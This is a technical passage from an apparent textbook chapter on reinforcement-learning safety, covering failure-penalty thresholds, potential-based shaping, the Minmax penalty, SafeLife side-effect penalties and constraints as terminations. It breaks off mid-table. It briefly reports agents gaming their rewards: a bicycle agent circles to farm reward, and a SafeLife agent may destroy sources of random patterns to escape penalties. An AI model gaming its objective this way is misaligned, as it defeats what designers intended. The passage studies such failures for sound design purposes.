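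The premise about T fails in many standard models. Engineers often model a walking robot as an inverted pendulum, and this model contains states from which a fall is certain but takes infinitely many steps. Massiani and colleagues argue that the model is wrong about these states, since computations and experience with real robots suggest that a walker that can avoid falling can stop within two steps. They compare it to a model of honeybee landing in which the bee slows down so steadily that it never touches the surface, whereas real bees land because their legs reach the surface first.

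### The shelf

The theorem's simplest example is a robot on a shelf of length 1. It drives at a speed of 0.2, so it takes five units of time to cross. At the far end it can rest with a reward of 0. Per unit of time, it gets −1 anywhere else on the shelf and +1 while falling off the ledge. This badly designed reward encourages the robot to jump, so the penalty for hitting the ground must offset that incentive.

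Suppose the robot stands at the ledge, the fall lasts 1 unit of time, and there is no discounting. Driving to the far end costs 5 and falling gains 1, so the penalty must exceed 6. With a time constant of 1, the drive costs only 0.993, because its later part hardly counts. The fall gains 0.632, and the penalty at the bottom counts for 36.8% of its size. Falling is the worse choice if

0.632 − 0.368·p < −0.993

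which requires p to be above 4.4. If the fall lasts 3 units, it gains 0.950 and the penalty counts for only 5.0% of its size, so p must exceed 39. With a fall of 5 units, the threshold is 295. On this task the general formula gives exactly the same thresholds.

The robot collects slightly more reward during a longer fall, but most of the increase in the required penalty comes from the factor e^(T/τ), which depends on how long failure takes relative to how far ahead the agent plans. With a fall of 1 unit, a robot with a time constant of 0.25 needs a penalty of 27. A longer time constant lowers the required penalty only up to a point. At a time constant of 5 the threshold is 5.0, slightly higher than at 1, because the long drive to safety, which lowers the robot's return, is also discounted less.

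Massiani and colleagues conclude from this that if one doomed state leads to another, the designer should penalise the first. On the shelf, that means penalising the robot as it crosses the ledge. The threshold then drops from 4.4 to 1.6 for a fall of 1 unit, from 39 to 1.9 for 3 units, and from 295 to 2.0 for 5 units.

This is compatible with the pole-balancing experiments, where some agents still failed when the fear model flagged only doomed states. Penalizing doomed states lowers the value of the step that leads into them, which is enough when the optimum is computed exactly. The neural networks in those experiments evidently needed the penalty to start at earlier states.

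### The satellite

A graded penalty usually covers more than doomed states, and the second example shows why that matters. A satellite moves up or down under gravity, the outward pull of its circular motion and a weak thruster. It fails if its height drops to 1, where it crashes, or reaches 15, where it loses radio contact. The forces balance at a height of 10. A satellite at height 14 moving outwards at 5 units per second is still in contact but doomed, because the thruster can remove only about 1 unit of speed per second.

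Massiani and colleagues divided height and speed into a grid of 401 by 301 points, used a discount factor of 0.6 per one-second step, and computed the exact value function for several rewards:

| Reward | Threshold penalty |
|---|---|
| 1 when at rest at height 10, otherwise 0 | Any penalty above 0 |
| 0 everywhere | Any penalty above 0 |
| 1 at any height from 9 to 11, whatever the speed | 111 |
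| −1 at speeds of 2 or more, and a cost for using the thruster | 136 |

The third reward relaxes the first, but it also rewards some states in which failure is already unavoidable, because a satellite can cross the rewarded band too fast to stop. Discounting then weakens the penalty for that failure. With a discount factor of 0.6, a penalty of 111 seven steps away is worth only 3.1, not much more than the 2.5 that a reward of 1 on every step forever would be worth.

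The fourth reward is never positive. It only penalizes high speed and heavy thruster use, as many designers would. A fast satellite that can still be saved has to brake for several steps and accumulates penalties as it does, whereas a satellite that fails receives no further penalties. If the failure penalty is small, some recoverable states therefore have a lower value than some states from which failure is unavoidable.

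In general, negative reward on doomed states or positive reward on recoverable states never raises the threshold and may lower it. Positive reward on doomed states or negative reward on recoverable states can raise it.

Penalties graded by nearness put negative reward on recoverable states by design. The shelf shows how much this can matter. Suppose the designer adds a penalty of 1 per unit of time on the last 0.4 of the shelf before the ledge, during the fall, or in both places:

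| Where the extra penalty applies | Threshold, fall of 1 unit | Threshold, fall of 3 units |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 4.4 | 39 |
| During the fall | 2.7 | 20 |
| On the shelf, near the ledge | 6.8 | 56 |
| Both | 5.1 | 37 |

The penalty near the ledge raises the threshold because a robot standing there has to drive through the penalised stretch to reach safety. A designer who can't tell exactly where recoverable states end will usually be in the last row's situation, where the two effects partly cancel and the threshold can move either way. The graded penalty may still speed up learning, but it doesn't replace a failure penalty and may require a bigger one.

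The same mechanism made the always-on fear penalty in the previous section backfire. It may also explain a result in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), where a robot arm has to reach a goal among pillars. Each step subtracts the arm's distance to the goal plus 0.05 from the reward, and a collision subtracts 0.2 by default. In preliminary runs in which a collision ended the episode, the policy trained without a graded term for nearness to the pillars ended up colliding every time. At a distance of 0.3 from the goal, one more step subtracts 0.35 before any bonus for progress, which is more than the 0.2 penalty for a collision that ends the episode.

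### Imagining the near future

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, derived a similar bound with a shorter argument. They start from the idea that a driver trying not to hit a pedestrian only needs to look ahead for as long as the car takes to stop. They assume that from any doomed state, failure follows within H steps. In their scheme, an agent that fails stays in the failed state and receives −C on every step from then on.

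An unsafe action can earn at most the highest reward r_max for H steps, followed by −C forever. A safe action earns at least the lowest reward r_min forever. The safe action is better in every case if

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max

With rewards between 0 and 1, the required penalty per step is:

| Steps until failure | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 37,600 |

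Dividing these figures by 1 − γ converts them into a single penalty at the moment of failure. The 1.7 becomes about 173, close to the 177 that Massiani and colleagues' discrete-time formula gives for the same numbers. The 37,600 becomes about 376,000, on a task where an agent can earn at most 10 in total. A discount factor that looks only slightly lower can therefore make a failure penalty useless in practice if failure is slow to arrive. Both formulas assume that actions have deterministic outcomes. When outcomes are random, even a careful agent may fail through bad luck, and *ROSARL* (2023) learns an estimate of the required penalty from the agent's own value estimates.

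Thomas and colleagues built the bound into a learning algorithm called SMBPO. It trains several neural networks to predict the robot's next state and uses them to simulate ten steps ahead from states the robot has actually visited. It penalizes failures in these simulations too, so the agent can learn about many falls without the robot falling each time. After each episode, it recalculates C from the formula, using the lowest and highest rewards seen so far, so nobody has to tune the penalty by hand.

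The tests used four simulated robots: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged cheetah that must not touch the ground with its head, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. Thomas and colleagues first removed the usual bonus for every step without a fall. This bonus works much like a failure penalty, because an agent that falls loses all the later bonuses, so keeping it would have made the comparison less clear.

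Averaged over five runs, SMBPO earned at least as much reward as four model-free safety methods, with a fraction of their failures. Those methods had no predictive model, so the comparison doesn't show how much the penalty contributed. A better comparison is with MBPO, the same algorithm with C set to 0. MBPO learned about as quickly but failed more often.

The guarantee doesn't fully apply to the program that Thomas and colleagues tested. The guarantee requires the agent to judge each action by its worst predicted outcome. In practice, this made the agent too cautious to explore, so they used the average prediction instead. A single run could also take up to 72 hours on one graphics processor.

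### Choosing several weights at once

In practice, reward functions often combine a failure penalty with a bonus for finishing the task, a guidance reward for getting closer to the goal and a deduction for fuel or time used. Ni, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control*, derived ranges for the weights of all these terms together. In their test task, three agents on a plane have to cover three landmarks within 25 steps while staying at least 0.3 apart. A collision ends the episode.

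Without discounting, the penalty must exceed the bonus for finishing. Agents that collide then end up below zero even if they finish on the same step, and agents that never finish get at most zero. The charge for movement must be small enough that finishing safely still leaves agents above zero. Ni and colleagues used a bonus of 10, a penalty of 10.5 and a charge of 0.12 per move, so even the maximum of 75 moves subtracts only 9.

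When the aim is to finish as fast as possible, a discount factor of 0.99 replaces the charge for time, and the required penalty again includes an exponential factor. A collision may come as late as the time limit, while the bonus may come as early as the quickest possible finish. If these are n steps apart, the penalty must exceed the bonus multiplied by 0.99^(−n). With n = 22, a bonus of 10 requires a penalty of about 12.5. A discount factor of 0.9 would require about 100.

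The quickest possible finish isn't known in advance, so the agents first learn the task with no rule against collisions to find out how fast it can be done. The designer then sets the failure penalty and trains them with a safe distance of 0.25, then 0.3. The designer uses the resulting policy to measure how much movement a safe finish takes and sets the penalty for each move in the last stage accordingly. Each stage starts from the previous stage's policy, so by the last stage the agents no longer need the guidance reward.

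Ni and colleagues then varied the penalty for the fastest-finish task, with three runs for each setting:

| Penalty | Result compared with 12.5 |
|---|---|
| 1.25 (below the bound) | More collisions |
| 125 (far above the bound) | No increase in collisions, but more missed goals and longer runs |

In the least-movement task, a penalty ten times too small again led to more collisions, and one ten times larger than necessary led to more moves. The full scheme also outperformed the test environment's default reward, but that comparison changed the reward, the rule for ending episodes and the training stages together.

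The tests provide less evidence about the guidance reward. Its weight of 0.035 appears to be more than twenty times the maximum given by the paper's formula, so good results with that weight don't confirm the formula.

### Large penalties and neural networks

By the theorem, a penalty of 125 is as good as one of 12.5, but Ni and colleagues' agents learned worse with the larger penalty. Thomas and colleagues saw a milder form of the same trade-off when they set C by hand. Larger values of C led to substantially fewer failures, but the robots took longer to earn high rewards. Large failure penalties also caused problems in the drone experiments described in the previous section.

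None of this contradicts the theorem, which describes the optimal policy and not how an agent finds it. Massiani and colleagues say that their analysis breaks down for neural networks. The proof requires the value of recoverable states to be independent of the value of doomed ones, but a network's parameters are shared between them, so a very low value for doomed states can also lower the values of recoverable ones. Whether a finite penalty still guarantees safety in that case is an open question.

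For the shelf with a fall of 5 units, a penalty of 295 gives values from about −295 just above the ground to 0 at the far end of the shelf. The values on the shelf itself all lie between −0.993 and 0. A network with an error of 1% of the full range is off by about 3, three times the difference between the best and worst places on the shelf. It can therefore learn that hitting the ground is terrible without learning which way the robot should drive.

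Any sufficiently large penalty is equally good in theory, but the smallest one that works is usually the best in practice. The formula suggests ways to lower that minimum. Designers can apply the penalty as soon as failure becomes certain, give no reward after that point, and avoid penalising the manoeuvres that bring the agent back to safety. If the minimum is still high, they can raise the penalty gradually during training, as Lipton and colleagues did with their fear factor.

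Some popular algorithms also change the agent's objective. Soft actor-critic (SAC), which is widely used for robots, adds a bonus for keeping the policy random, multiplied by a weight called the temperature. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) proves that with this bonus, no finite penalty makes the policy perfectly safe, because the policy gives every action some probability. But if the penalty exceeds a finite threshold, the most probable action in each recoverable state is safe, and engineers often use only that action after training. A higher temperature requires a higher penalty.

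The bonus for randomness also keeps the agent away from the limit. Fewer actions are safe near a limit, so a safe policy must be less random there and earns less of the bonus. In one test, the agent got more reward the closer it held a pendulum to an angle of 40°, where its motor was too weak to stop the pendulum from falling. A flat penalty of 90 applied only beyond 90°. The trained agents leaned the pendulum towards the target but stopped before the angle at which they could no longer recover it, and they stopped earlier when the temperature was higher. Agents trained at higher temperatures also withstood stronger random disturbances. The failure penalty thus produced a safety margin without being graded, much as random variation in speed did for the car.

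Too much of this caution can keep a robot from doing its task. With a failure penalty of 500, higher temperatures made the one-legged hopper more resistant to disturbances but slower, and some of the trained hoppers just stood still.

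## A grid with lava: chance, and penalties for coming close

The threshold penalties for the shelf and the satellite don't account for chance. On a slippery floor, a policy may fail, and the failure penalty counts only in proportion to the probability that it does.

Researchers often study this in a gridworld, a simulated floor of square cells that the agent crosses one step at a time. Suppose some cells contain lava, which ends the episode if the agent enters it.

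### Two routes to the goal

The agent can reach the goal by two routes. The short one takes 4 steps. Each of the first 3 steps leads to a cell beside the lava, but with probability q the agent slips into the lava instead. The long route takes 8 steps and is completely safe. Every step gives a reward of −1, a fall adds a further penalty of P, and there is no discounting.

The long route always costs 8. On the short route the agent takes its second step only if it didn't slip on the first, and so on, so the expected number of steps is

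1 + (1 − q) + (1 − q)² + (1 − q)³

and the chance of a fall is 1 − (1 − q)³. With a slip chance of 5%, the short route takes 3.71 steps on average and ends in the lava 14.3% of the time. The long route is better if 3.71 + 0.143·P is more than 8, which requires a lava penalty above about 30.

With a slip chance of 1%, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 137. The detour still takes about 4 extra steps but now prevents far fewer falls, so the penalty for each fall must be larger to make the detour worthwhile. For a slip chance q, the threshold is roughly 4/(3q), which grows without limit as slips become rarer. If the agent never slips, both routes are safe and no lava penalty makes the long one better.

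Rare slips also make the penalty harder to learn from. At a 1% slip rate, the agent falls into the lava on about 1 in 34 passes along the short route, so it has a 5% chance of never falling in over 100 passes.

### A charge on every step beside the lava

Suppose the slip chance is 1% and the lava penalty stays at 30, which is too small. The designer adds a charge c for every step beside the lava, whether or not the agent slips. This is a simple graded penalty, since it applies to near-violations as well as falls. The agent takes 2.97 such steps on average, so the short route now costs

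3.94 + 0.89 + 2.97·c

where 0.89 is the lava penalty multiplied by the chance of a fall. The total exceeds 8 once c is above about 1.07. The table gives both thresholds for several slip chances.

| Slip chance per step | Chance of a fall on the short route | Lava penalty needed with no charge | Charge needed with a lava penalty of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No penalty is enough | 1.33 |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 1,337 | 1.31 |
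| 1% | 3.0% | 137 | 1.07 |
| 2% | 5.9% | 70 | 0.80 |
| 5% | 14.3% | 30.1 | 0.004 |

The agent incurs the charge on every pass, so it can compare the routes much sooner. The short route has an average cost of 9.88, which is 1.88 more than the long route, under either a lava penalty of 200 with no charge or a lava penalty of 30 with a charge of 1.7. With the penalty of 200, the cost of a single pass has a standard deviation of about 34, because most passes cost 4 and a few cost over 200. The agent needs about 1,300 passes before the gap of 1.88 is twice the standard error of its average cost. With the charge, the standard deviation is 4.5 and the agent needs about 23 passes.

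The first row of the table shows the drawback. When the agent never slips, any penalty above 4/3 for coming close makes it take a detour that prevents no falls. Even with a 1% chance of slipping, the detour is worthwhile only if a fall is really as bad as 137 steps. If a fall is only as bad as 30 steps, the short route is better, so a penalty that causes the detour makes the agent worse off.

The right penalty also depends on the map. If the safe route took 12 steps instead of 8, a penalty of 1.07 would no longer be enough at 1%, and the designer would need about 2.4. There is a similar trade-off between clearance from the pillars and path length for the robot arm in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*.

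### A charge with a refund

A designer who only wants the agent to learn faster can use potential-based shaping, a method of adding penalties without changing which policy is best. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published the proof in 1999.

Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations* show why a guarantee is useful. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, collecting the reward on the half of each lap that approached the goal and receiving no penalty on the other half. The robot arm also gets a bonus for progress without a matching penalty for moving away, but it is penalised for its distance from the goal, so lingering lowers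 its total reward.

The solution is to take back on the way out whatever the agent received on the way in. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds to the reward for moving from s to s′ the amount

F = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

By the theorem, a policy is optimal with the shaped reward R + F exactly when it is optimal with the original reward R. Without discounting, the theorem also requires that every policy eventually end the episode and that the final state have a potential of 0.

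The proof takes a few lines. Let Q(s, a) be the best expected return after taking action a in state s. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which splits a return into the next reward and everything after it:

Q(s, a) = E[R + γ·max Q(s′, a′)]

The maximum is over the next action a′. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γ·Φ(s′) on the right:

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ·max(Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

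The terms R + γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s) are the shaped reward, so Q − Φ satisfies the Bellman equation of the shaped task. Because that equation has only one solution, Q − Φ gives the best returns there. Φ(s) is the same for every action available in s, and subtracting it doesn't change which action is best. The same identity holds for the return of any fixed policy, so near-optimal policies stay near-optimal.

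On the lava grid, let every cell beside the lava have a potential of −10, and every other cell, including the goal and the lava, a potential of 0. The potentials subtract 10 from the agent's reward when it steps next to the lava, change nothing while it walks along the lava, and add 10 when it steps from there onto the goal or slips into the lava. Every complete run therefore adds up to the same total as before. With a slip chance of 1% and a lava penalty of 30, the agent still loses 4.83 on average on the short route and 8 on the long one, and no potential, however large, makes it take the long one.

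With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the agent loses 9.9 when it moves next to the lava, gains 0.1 for each further step there and gets 10 back at the end, so the discounted sum is again zero.

The theorem depends on refunding the charge after a fall, though the refund may look like a mistake. Without it, a fall from a cell beside the lava is penalized by 10 more than before, so the charge becomes an extra failure penalty. This extra penalty is weak because it doesn't apply to falls on the first step, before the agent has incurred any charge. With a lava penalty of 30 and a slip chance of 1%, the unrefunded charge would have to exceed about 161 to change the route.

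### What a refunded charge can do

Potential-based shaping can still change how quickly the agent learns, because it helps the agent tell good moves from bad ones before it reaches the goal. Ng, Harada and Russell tried it on a grid where each move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise goes in a random direction. Each step gives a reward of −1. They reasoned that an agent heading for the goal makes about 0.8 cells of progress per step, so a rough estimate of a cell's value is minus its distance from the goal divided by 0.8. With this estimate as the potential, a step towards the goal gives −1 + 1.25 = +0.25, and a step away gives −1 − 1.25 = −2.25.

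The ideal potential is the optimal value function. With it, the best return in the shaped task is zero from every state, so the agent does not have to learn values that differ between states. A designer who knew this function would not need to train the agent, but an approximation can also help.

The internal signal in Barto, Sutton and Anderson's pole balancer was a shaped reward of exactly this form, with the learned critic's prediction as the potential. The critic learns its potential from experience, while in shaping the designer supplies one in advance. Course slides from Brown University (2024) suggest basing the potential on the pole's angle from upright. If the potential is minus that angle, a push that tips the pole further loses reward immediately, and a push that rights it gains that reward back. A poorly chosen potential can slow learning or waste exploration, but it can't change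 which policy is best.

Conversely, for any shaping reward that lacks this form, some task exists in which it changes the best policy, as the Brown slides note. A designer who knows the task can use other shaping rewards too, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the 1999 result to the full set of reward changes that preserve optimal policies in a given task. On the lava grid, for example, a plain penalty of 0.5 per step is not potential-based, but at a slip chance of 1% the short route is still the best.

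If a penalty for coming close to the lava is fully given back when the agent moves away, it can speed up learning but can't make up for too small a penalty for entering the lava. To change the agent's route, the designer has to give back less than the full penalty for coming close or raise the penalty for entering.

### The Minmax penalty

The two-route grid has a simple formula for its threshold because the designer knows both routes and the slip chance. In *ROSARL*, Geraud Nangue Tasse and colleagues at the University of the Witwatersrand look for a penalty that works without this knowledge. They call a policy safe if it minimizes the probability of ending in an unsafe state, since chance may make zero impossible. The Minmax penalty is the smallest penalty for unsafe states that makes every optimal policy safe, whatever rewards the task gives elsewhere.

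Their bound on it uses two properties of the environment. The diameter D is the longest expected time to the end of an episode, over all policies that are sure to reach an end. The controllability C measures how much the agent's choices affect its chance of failing. In their proof it acts as the smallest difference in failure probability between a safe policy and an unsafe one. If rewards per step lie between R_min and R_max, a sufficient penalty is anything above

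(R_max − R_min)·D/C

As in the earlier bounds, the penalty must outweigh the most that an unsafe policy can gain. Here that is (R_max − R_min)·D, the gap between the highest and lowest rewards multiplied by the number of steps in the longest run. An unsafe policy fails more often by at least C, so it loses at least C times the penalty.

On the two-route grid, the longest run takes 8 steps. At a slip chance of 1%, the routes differ in failure probability by 0.0297. If rewards can lie anywhere between −1 and 0, the formula gives a threshold of 8/0.0297, or about 269, while the actual threshold is 137. At 5%, the formula gives 56 and the actual threshold is 30. The formula gives higher values because it covers every possible reward in that range. For example, if each step has a reward of 0 on the short route and −1 on the long route, the actual threshold at a 1% slip chance is about 269.

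The argument works only if R_max, the upper end of the range, is at least 0. Every step on the grid gives a reward of exactly −1, but setting both R_min and R_max to −1 would make the formula's penalty zero, which is too small. This would count −1 on every step of the longest run as the best possible return, when a shorter run has a higher return.

A small C also causes a practical problem. If two ways of driving a robot differ in risk by one in a million, the formula gives a penalty of at least a million times the possible gain in reward. Neural networks work badly with penalties far larger than the other rewards, as the previous section described.

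In the first version of the theorem, the bound was also exact, so any smaller penalty would leave the optimal policy unsafe for all task rewards. The grid is a counterexample, since a penalty of 200 is below 269 but already makes the long route best at 1%. A 2024 poster for *ROSARL* replaces this claim with a lower and an upper bound. According to the poster, accurately estimating the Minmax penalty is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in general.

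### Estimating the penalty during training

The algorithm is much simpler than the theory. *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, describes it in one sentence. The agent tracks the lowest and highest state values it has estimated and uses the difference as the penalty for entering an unsafe state. This method can be used with any learning algorithm that estimates values, and it adds no settings for the designer to tune.

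The estimate uses the difference between the highest and lowest values in place of (R_max − R_min)·D, but omits the division by C. This is harmless if actions are deterministic, because C is then 1, but it can matter a great deal if the agent occasionally slips. On the two-route grid, exact values for the long route run from −8 at the start to 0 at the goal, so the estimated penalty would be 8, and at a slip chance of 1% the agent would take the short route. In practice the estimate may be much higher, because an untrained agent often falls into the lava, and each fall lowers the estimated values of nearby cells, which increases the penalty.

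*ROSARL* tested the method on a lava gridworld with three slip probabilities, using Q-learning, which estimates the return of each action in each state. The agent started next to the lava. With no slipping, a relatively small learned penalty was enough to keep failures low and returns high. With more slipping, the learned penalty grew and the agent chose longer, safer paths. Failures still became more frequent, and no policy could have entirely prevented this increase from that starting position.

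The learned penalty rose with the chance of slipping, whereas the threshold on the two-route grid drops from 137 to 30 as that chance goes from 1% to 5%. The threshold drops because a detour prevents more falls when slips are more common. The learned penalty rises because it depends on the spread of values, which widens as random moves lengthen the runs and cause more falls. If the safe route is free of risk, the learned penalty is therefore most likely to be too low when slips are rare.

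A harder test used Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with hazards. In the standard versions, an episode continues after the robot touches a hazard, but *ROSARL* changed the task so that contact ends the episode. It added the learned penalty to TRPO, a policy gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy. It compared this with plain TRPO and with two methods built for cost budgets, a Lagrangian version of TRPO and constrained policy optimization (CPO), both with a budget of zero.

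The three comparison methods earned high returns but kept a fairly high failure rate, because they had learned to drive quickly towards the goal along paths that often ended in a collision. The agent with the learned penalty failed far less often and still completed the task, though its return was lower because moving straight towards the goal earns more reward. A budget of zero is a severe test for methods that people usually run with budgets such as 25, so the result is weak evidence of how they compare when some violations are acceptable. In another navigation task with a simpler arrangement of hazards, random disturbances to the robot's actions barely changed the failure rate or the return.

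The method covers only unsafe states that end the episode, and it gives all of them the same penalty. A household robot would therefore treat breaking a vase and hitting a baby as equally bad. The single maximum penalty also made the researchers' agents very cautious. The researchers suggest smaller penalties for milder failures, which would let the agent pass closer to those states.

### When the safe route is hard to find

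On the two-route grid, a high enough charge sends the agent along the long, safe route to the goal, but only if the agent has learned that this route exists. Suppose reaching the goal is worth 10 points, the agent never slips, and standing still costs nothing. The long route then earns 10 − 8 = 2 points. An agent that knows both routes switches to the long one when the charge passes 4/3. An agent that has never found the long route keeps using the short one until the charge passes 2, and then stops moving.

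SafeLife, a set of grid puzzles based on Conway's Game of Life, shows something similar on a larger scale. In the Game of Life, cells switch on and off according to their neighbours, so one careless step can destroy a whole pattern. The puzzles test whether an agent can do its job without side effects. Wainwright (2020), in *Introducing the SafeLife Leaderboard*, compares the agent to a household robot that should fetch the coffee without stepping on the cat.

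The simplest remedy is a graded penalty, multiplied by a weight λ, whenever a cell changes from its starting state. Partnership on AI, the non-profit that released SafeLife, calls this a poor way to measure side effects and used it mainly to illustrate the difficulty. For the benchmark's final safety score, according to *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020), the program instead keeps the board running after the episode ends and averages its state over a series of steps, because a small disturbance can grow long after the agent has finished.

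*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) reports that when agents trained without a penalty, their side effects fell by 30–50% early in training, as they stopped wandering and concentrated on their goals. Side effects then hardly fell further, while performance continued to rise. A large penalty made agents do nothing.

The penalty did even worse on boards with patterns that change at random. The agent was penalised for changes it hadn't caused, and these penalties overwhelmed the reward for the task. It also had a reason to push the board back towards its starting state, against the board's natural behaviour. According to a guide hosted by Weights & Biases, a company whose software tracks machine-learning experiments, the agent may also destroy the sources of random patterns to stop the penalties.

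Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* presents a sweep over different values of λ on three SafeLife tasks. It combines performance and safety into one score:

score = 75·(reward) + 25·(1 − length/1000) − 200·(side effects)

In the first task, agents had to build patterns in marked squares with other patterns in the way. They could earn a moderately high reward or cause few side effects, but not both. Every agent in the sweep scored below 0, which is the score for doing nothing for all 1,000 steps.

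In the second task, the agent had to reach an exit by crossing either a region of fragile patterns, which a single step nearby might ruin, or a region of random patterns that soon covered any trace of the agent. Side effects fell with larger penalties but remained substantial at every value of λ, and no agent reliably learned to choose the random region. Changing the discount factor made little difference. The simple penalty gave the agent little reason to choose the random region, because cells there change all the time and the penalty counted those changes too.

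Removing patterns was the easiest task, and most agents scored well above 0. When λ was small, its exact value had little effect on safety or performance. Above about 0.35, performance fell quickly, and at slightly higher values side effects dropped to nearly zero because the agent had stopped pursuing the reward. Between these two drops, agents did the task badly and still caused damage, probably because the penalties interfered with learning the task before they were large enough to make the agent stop. No value of λ produced an agent that was both safer and good at the task, so tuning λ more finely would not have helped.

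## A four-legged robot: ending the reward outright or by degrees

A designer can end the agent's reward after a violation instead of choosing a penalty weight as in SafeLife. The agent then loses everything it would have earned from that moment on, so the penalty is larger when the agent is doing better. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that earns 1 point per step loses about 100 points, while one early in training that earns 0.1 per step loses about 10.

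Losing future reward can still be too small a penalty to deter a violation. Suppose a robot can earn 1 per step indefinitely by staying within its limits, or 3 per step for 50 steps in a reckless manoeuvre that ends in a violation and terminates the episode. With a discount factor of 0.99, the safe option is worth 100 and the reckless one 118. The designer can make the safe option worth more by adding a failure penalty of more than 30.6 at termination. Adding more than 0.306 to the reward on every step also works, because termination then forfeits more future reward.

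### Ending the episode at the first violation

In *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021) turned this idea into a general method. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical description of a task with states, actions and rewards.) They take a task with a cost budget and change it so that an agent whose total cost exceeds the budget moves to an end state, receives a termination reward and earns nothing more. They prove that in a deterministic task, a low enough termination reward makes the best policy the same as in the original task, by much the same argument as for threshold penalties.

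Termination also saves the agent from learning how to behave in states it should never enter. If 500 of a task's 1,000 states are forbidden and the agent can't leave them, then in theory any learner on the original task loses, in the worst case, about twice as much reward during training as a suitable learner on the version with termination. In tests with a simulated hopper, walker and humanoid, agents learned to move only when a fall ended the episode.

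But short episodes show the agent little of its surroundings, so Sun and colleagues added a recurrent network, which summarises the last few steps and helps the agent apply what it has learned to unfamiliar states. In a maze with lava, their agent reached the goal in 10 of 10 runs on an easy layout and 8 of 10 on a hard one, while Lagrangian PPO reached it in 3 and 1.

They also describe a task where termination at the first violation can't work. The agent starts inside a ring of forbidden ground and has a budget that allows one crossing. If the designer ends the episode at first contact, the agent never learns what to do on the other side.

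### Ending it by degrees

A walking robot starts training in a similar position, because at first almost everything it does breaks some limit. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, short for "Constraints as Terminations", trained a light four-legged robot called Solo-12 with more than 60 limits. They replaced the abrupt end with a termination probability δ, which grows with the size of the violation:

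δ = max over all limits i of pᵢ · min(cᵢ⁺ / cᵢᵐᵃˣ, 1)

Here cᵢ⁺ is the amount by which the robot exceeds limit i, and is zero while it keeps the limit. The quantity cᵢᵐᵃˣ is a running estimate of the largest recent violation of that limit, and pᵢ is a ceiling chosen by the designer. The agent maximises the expected value of

Σ γᵗ · (1 − δ₀)(1 − δ₁)…(1 − δₜ) · rₜ

The product is the probability that the reward has continued up to step t. The program multiplies the rewards by this probability instead of drawing random numbers to decide whether the reward ends. This gives the same average with less noise.

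Solo-12 should not apply more than 3 newton-metres of torque at any joint. Suppose the largest recent violation was 2 newton-metres over the limit, and the robot now applies 3.5, which is 0.5 over. This is a quarter of the recent maximum, so with a ceiling of 0.25 the termination probability is 0.0625. A single such step reduces the robot's reward from that step on by 6.25%. If the violation continues, each step counts for 0.99 × 0.9375 = 0.928 of the one before, and the planning horizon shrinks from about 100 steps to about 14. At 50 decisions per second, the horizon falls from 2 seconds to less than 0.3.

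The table shows the return of a robot that earns 1 per step and keeps violating a limit by the same amount. Without violations, the return would be 100.

| Violation as a share of the recent maximum | Ceiling 0.05 | Ceiling 0.25 | Ceiling 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67 | 28 | 8.3 |
| 25% | 44 | 13 | 2.9 |
| 50% | 28 | 6.5 | 1.0 |
| 100% | 16 | 2.9 | 0 |

Even with the lowest ceiling, a robot loses much of its reward if it keeps violating a constraint, but it always earns more by reducing the violation. If any violation ended the reward outright, every entry would be 0, and the robot would earn nothing extra for making a violation smaller.

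After each batch of experience, the program updates the running maximum:

new maximum = τ · old maximum + (1 − τ) · largest violation in the batch

The decay rate τ, between 0 and 1, makes the estimate change gradually. As the robot improves, its largest violations shrink and the estimated maximum falls. Once the robot's worst violation is 0.5 newton-metres over the limit, that violation brings the full 0.25 instead of 0.0625. The penalty therefore doesn't fade as violations become milder. But a single extreme violation can raise the maximum and temporarily weaken the penalty for all ordinary ones.

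Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* that only the worst violation counts at each step. A robot that breaks five limits at once is penalized only for the worst of them. This matters when there are many limits. If 60 limits each had an independent 6.25% chance of ending the reward, the chance of the reward continuing past a single step would be about 2%. When only the highest probability applies, the chance is 93.75%.

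The method needs only a few changes to PPO's training loop:

1. Collect a batch of experience as usual. The simulated robot keeps moving after a violation, so it can practise recovering.
2. Compute δ for every step.
3. Multiply each reward by 1 − δ.
4. Store δ where PPO normally records a 1 if the episode ended and a 0 if it didn't. The critic then counts only a share 1 − δ of the value of the next state.
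5. Update the policy as usual.

The formula requires no extra networks to train, and other projects have adopted it unchanged, including *Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors* (2025). It grades violations only by severity, whereas Panchal and colleagues use a termination probability that rises above zero before the limit is reached.

### Four methods on flat ground

Chane-Sane and colleagues first trained simulated robots to walk on flat ground at a commanded speed, without any view of the terrain. They compared four methods, with four training runs each:

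- **Hard termination:** any violation ends the reward, as in the method of Sun and colleagues.
- **Ceiling of 1 for every limit:** the graded formula at full strength.
- **N-P3O:** a version of Zhang and colleagues' penalised policy optimisation.
- **Graded termination:** the full method, with lower ceilings for most limits.

| Method | Total reward | Time with a torque violation at any joint |
|---|---|---|
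| Hard termination | 0 | – |
| Ceiling of 1 for every limit | 0 | – |
| N-P3O | 593 | 8% |
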